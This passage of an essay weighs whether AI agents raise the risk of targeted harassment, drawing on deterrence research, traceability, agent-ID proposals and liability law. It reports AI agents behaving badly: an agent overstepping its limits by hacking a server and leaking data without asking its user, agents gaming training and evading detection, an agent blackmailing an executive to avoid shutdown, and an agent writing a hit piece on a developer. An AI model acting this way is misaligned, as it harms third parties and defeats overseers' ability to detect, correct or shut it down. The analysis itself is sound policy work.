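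An attack can lose money even when many of its possible victims are defenceless. Suppose one dog owner in 1,000 uses the dog's name as a banking password, and each of those accounts would bring in $500 on average. A thief who targets a million owners and spends $2 learning each dog's name would spend $2 million to steal $500,000. He would be better off leaving all the owners alone, including the 1,000 he could have robbed.

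If someone uses their dog's name as a password, a neighbor who knows the name could get into the account with little effort. The effort required can't explain why she doesn't steal from it, and Florêncio and Herley don't claim that it does. Their model covers only attackers who want nothing but money and don't know their victims, so it leaves out revenge, jealousy and curiosity. Herley later described attackers who spent several hours breaking into the journalist Matt Honan's accounts and wiping his devices, for no financial gain. He left the question of who is most at risk from such attackers to future research.

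### What scarce motive does to the argument about means

Suppose that over 1,000 years, people who know the schoolteacher would try to ruin her 20 times and succeed half the time. Strangers would try 10 times, and each attempt would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the sceptics' original odds, or 60 in 1,000 with a capable agent. All of these numbers are invented.

| Who attacks her | Attempts in 1,000 years | Successes without an agent | Successes if strangers have a capable agent |
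|---|---|---|---|
| People who know her | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Strangers | 10 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The agent makes each stranger 60 times as dangerous but adds only about 6% to the total danger, because nearly all of it came from people who already had the means. If AI instead made the people she knows ten times as willing to try, their successful attacks would rise from 10 to 100.

The result is different for somebody many strangers dislike. If strangers tried once a year, the agent would raise their successes from 1 to 60 and the total from 11 to 70. Scarce motive therefore suggests that the dispute about means matters more for a content creator with 100,000 followers than for most teachers, but it doesn't settle that dispute.

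Many people may also want to hurt or humiliate someone but find it too much effort. When Grok reduced the effort to a one-sentence request, its users made millions of sexualised images. This counts against the idea that hardly anyone is willing, though many users may have had nothing against the people in the pictures. The deepfake bullying that American principals reported is closer to a personal attack, but some of the pupils responsible would presumably have bullied the same people in another way.

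### The chance of getting caught

The chance of getting caught deters people far more than even draconian punishment, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises an essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. In a later review, quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*, Nagin calls the evidence that certainty deters "far more convincing and consistent" than the evidence that severity does. Harsher sentences add little deterrence, partly because offenders seldom know what the sentences are.

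If harassment carries a 10% chance of two years in prison, the average punishment is 0.2 years. If AI halves the chance of arrest and legislators double the sentence, the average stays the same, but this evidence suggests that people would fear the punishment less. Longer sentences for AI harassment are therefore unlikely to make up for a tool that hides the harasser.

People respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Exploring the Problem Space (2022), a blog, quotes Nagin's finding that novices and people who have never offended see a higher risk of punishment than experienced offenders do, and that getting away with a crime lowers the risk a person perceives. The man with the grudge may never have committed a crime, so fear probably restrains him more than it would a professional fraudster. An agent could weaken that fear by convincing him, even wrongly, that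 nobody will trace the attack to him. If he isn't caught after his first attempt, he will be less afraid to make a second.

This research mostly concerns ordinary crime, and one of its best examples is police patrolling the streets where crime is concentrated. Someone who harasses people online doesn't see those patrols. James Florence began harassing women in 2008 and continued for 16 years, mostly without AI, so the chance of getting caught for this sort of crime was not high before agents existed.

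Fear of being caught may also explain less of people's restraint than it seems to. The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *Perceptual Deterrence*, agrees that perceived certainty matters most, but reports that deterrence is an expensive way to get small gains in compliance and that other approaches work as well or better. If he is right, most people who could harm an acquaintance would probably still refrain even with less fear of arrest. But evidence about modest changes in enforcement is a poor guide to how people would behave if they thought they couldn't be traced.

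### Attackers who need no malice and fear no prison

The man who wants to ruin the teacher already has a motive, which most people lack, but he may still lack skill, time or nerve. An agent can supply some of the skill and time, and it may help with nerve too. If he writes an accusation himself, he has to choose each cruel sentence, and he can change his mind at any point before sending it. If he gives an agent one instruction and leaves it to work, he has fewer chances to reconsider. But a commercial model may refuse. Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom the MJ Rathbun agent attacked, told readers that ChatGPT or Claude would have refused such a request, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

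Human restraint gives the teacher much less protection from an agent that harms people in the course of another task. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes an example from a discussion paper by a Singaporean working group. A woman tells her assistant to book her a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. In its reasoning, the agent notes that it would normally ask her first, but concludes that she is asleep and the class might fill up. Nobody in the example wishes anyone harm, so the rarity of malicious people does not prevent the leak.

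The risk of detection may not restrain such an agent as it restrains people. *Panel: AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports what Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation said about the summer's attack on Hugging Face. He said that OpenAI's agents had been cheating in training, and that they went looking for information about how OpenAI evaluated them because they feared detection. Describing the agents as afraid may credit them with too much, but if his account is roughly right, the risk of detection led them to commit a further offence.

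An AI with its own aims can't go to prison, but its developer can shut it down or retrain it. If either would frustrate its goals, it has a reason to avoid detection, and it might behave well for as long as it expects people to notice misbehaviour. Karnofsky predicts this behaviour from AIs that are waiting for a chance to win. The threat of shutdown can also provoke an attack. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, the agent targeted the executive because he was about to shut it down.

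Clever people seldom attack strangers, but they have consciences, families and something to lose. We therefore shouldn't use their behavior to estimate the danger from such an AI. The AI might have been trained to behave at least as well, but how people behave is no evidence that it has.

### Whether an agent hides its operator

Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism and the courts all assume that people can trace actions to somebody, and that agents break this assumption. His own case partly supports him, since the operator of the agent that attacked him came forward anonymously and has never been publicly identified.

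The operator may still have been traceable. Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that he found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He also asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. He doesn't mention trying to get the operator's details through the police or a court, and a court can demand records that a blogger can't.

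An agent may leave more evidence than a person acting alone. Someone who writes an anonymous letter by hand leaves no record of his drafts. If he has an agent write it, the company that runs the model receives his instructions and the agent's intermediate steps, and it usually has his payment details. A hosting company may also have records of the machine the agent ran on. Companies sometimes act on what they see before anyone asks, as OpenAI did when it reported Darren Zhou to the FBI. However, Zhou had written about killing his former girlfriend, which is much easier to recognise as a threat than a request to research a teacher's career.

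Switching between several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, makes it harder for any one company to notice an attack in progress. It gives less protection against a later investigation, since the police can ask each company for its logs and combine them, if the companies have kept them. Somebody who runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer leaves no logs with a model company, but still leaves traces wherever the agent has an account.

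These records deter people only if somebody asks for them. A reader commented under Shambaugh's post that a stalker had set 300 bots on her, that she had closed accounts to escape them, and that the police weren't equipped to deal with it. Her story is unverified, but it is plausible that few police forces would seek records from four technology companies over a campaign of insults. Such records may lead people to expect more enforcement than there is, which helps deter attacks as long as potential attackers expect it too.

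### Identifiers for agents

Some researchers want to make it quicker to trace an agent to its operator. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system an identifier. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one user's chat session. They compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a single plane and gives investigators access to its history. The ID could come with further information, such as the company running the system, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

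They illustrate the idea with a man who has an agent make scam calls:

1. The agent creates subagents, perhaps using several AI companies, and each subagent gives its ID to a telephone service.
2. The service records the ID with every call.
3. Victims complain, and the service passes the IDs to the police.
4. The police get warrants for the AI companies' logs and follow the links from the subagents to the original agent and its user.

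The ID doesn't have to include the user's name, because the AI company can hold the name separately until someone produces a warrant. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could often find the man anyway by tracing internet addresses, so in this example the IDs may only save time. That could still help deter attacks, since the police will presumably trace more callers if each trace takes a day instead of a month.

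Operators with something to hide won't volunteer an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments or service providers could require IDs where they think agents can do the most damage, including large payments and services for contacting people, such as telephone networks, messaging and sites for hiring workers. An agent would need these same services to reach the teacher or send somebody to her school. But the paper recommends only limited experiments for now, and it would let agents without IDs keep using services, perhaps at a slower rate.

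The MJ Rathbun case shows a gap that the paper had already identified. A user can run his own software that calls models from several companies. Each company sees only the requests to its own model and may not detect that they belong to one larger agent. A person can also avoid an ID requirement by having the agent write the accusation and sending it himself.

IDs could also harm innocent people. If an attacker's agent can pass as someone else's, that person may be accused and lack the expertise to rebut the accusation. Chan and colleagues discuss digital signatures as a defence and warn investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper on the same idea, adds that IDs could help attackers single out particular agents and their users. It also suggests that, besides aiding investigations, IDs could let a service block one harmful agent without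 blocking the others, just as an operating system can stop one misbehaving program because every running program has a number.

Tracing an agent to its operator becomes harder when agents delegate work. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, describes one company's agent passing a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third's. No human chose that combination, and the business that started the task may not know which other agents took part. She wants governments to require records of these handovers before the courts have to improvise.

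### Who answers for an agent in court

If the police can prove that the man told his agent to destroy the teacher's reputation, the agent's involvement is unlikely to help him, because he intended the harm. He may claim that he only asked it to look into her and that it did the rest by itself, which could make him harder to convict. But the National Institute of Justice reports no evidence that a higher chance of conviction, as distinct from a higher chance of getting caught, deters people more. If the same is true here, agents weaken deterrence mainly by making attackers harder to identify, and much less by giving them an excuse.

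The excuse matters more when the operator really didn't intend harm. US law hasn't settled who is responsible for an agent's actions, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*. Courts may ask whether the operator authorised the conduct, explicitly or by repeatedly allowing similar conduct, or knowingly accepted the benefits afterwards. A victim could also sue for negligence, which generally means showing that the operator owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury the law recognises. A company that let an agent write to a reviewer's employer without supervision might have trouble defending itself.

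Blaming the software is already a weak defence. Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information about a discount, was "a separate legal entity", but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or argue that others share the blame, so the law doesn't make an operator liable for everything an agent does.

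When three companies' agents interact, the statute's wording seems to take the defence away from all three, though Srinivasan objects that it doesn't specify which company loses it. She also raises a harder problem, which is proving how much each company contributed without records of what passed between the agents.

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, and an agent's operator may not have had one. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* predicts that prosecutors will struggle with this and may rely more on civil law. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a proposal by the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay. Courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, so under the proposal they could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind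 it. They would consider, among other factors, whether the agent kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, as the agent in the British test did for 34 hours. No court has adopted this as a legal test.

Congress is considering a more direct approach. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which could expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability. The bill has not become law, and *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) describes it as concerning agents that hack, so it might not cover a defamatory blog post. The same article reports that one major AI provider's contracts make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. This could give those customers a strong reason to supervise their agents, but only if they have read the contract and expect a lawsuit.

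All of these rules require a person or company that can be held responsible. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to borrow from medieval English animal law, which held owners responsible for dangerous dogs. Wolves were dangerous and had no owners, so people killed them. An AI that had escaped its operator's control would be closer to a wolf, and the teacher would have nobody to sue. She would have to rely on the companies whose computers and accounts it used to notice it and shut it out.
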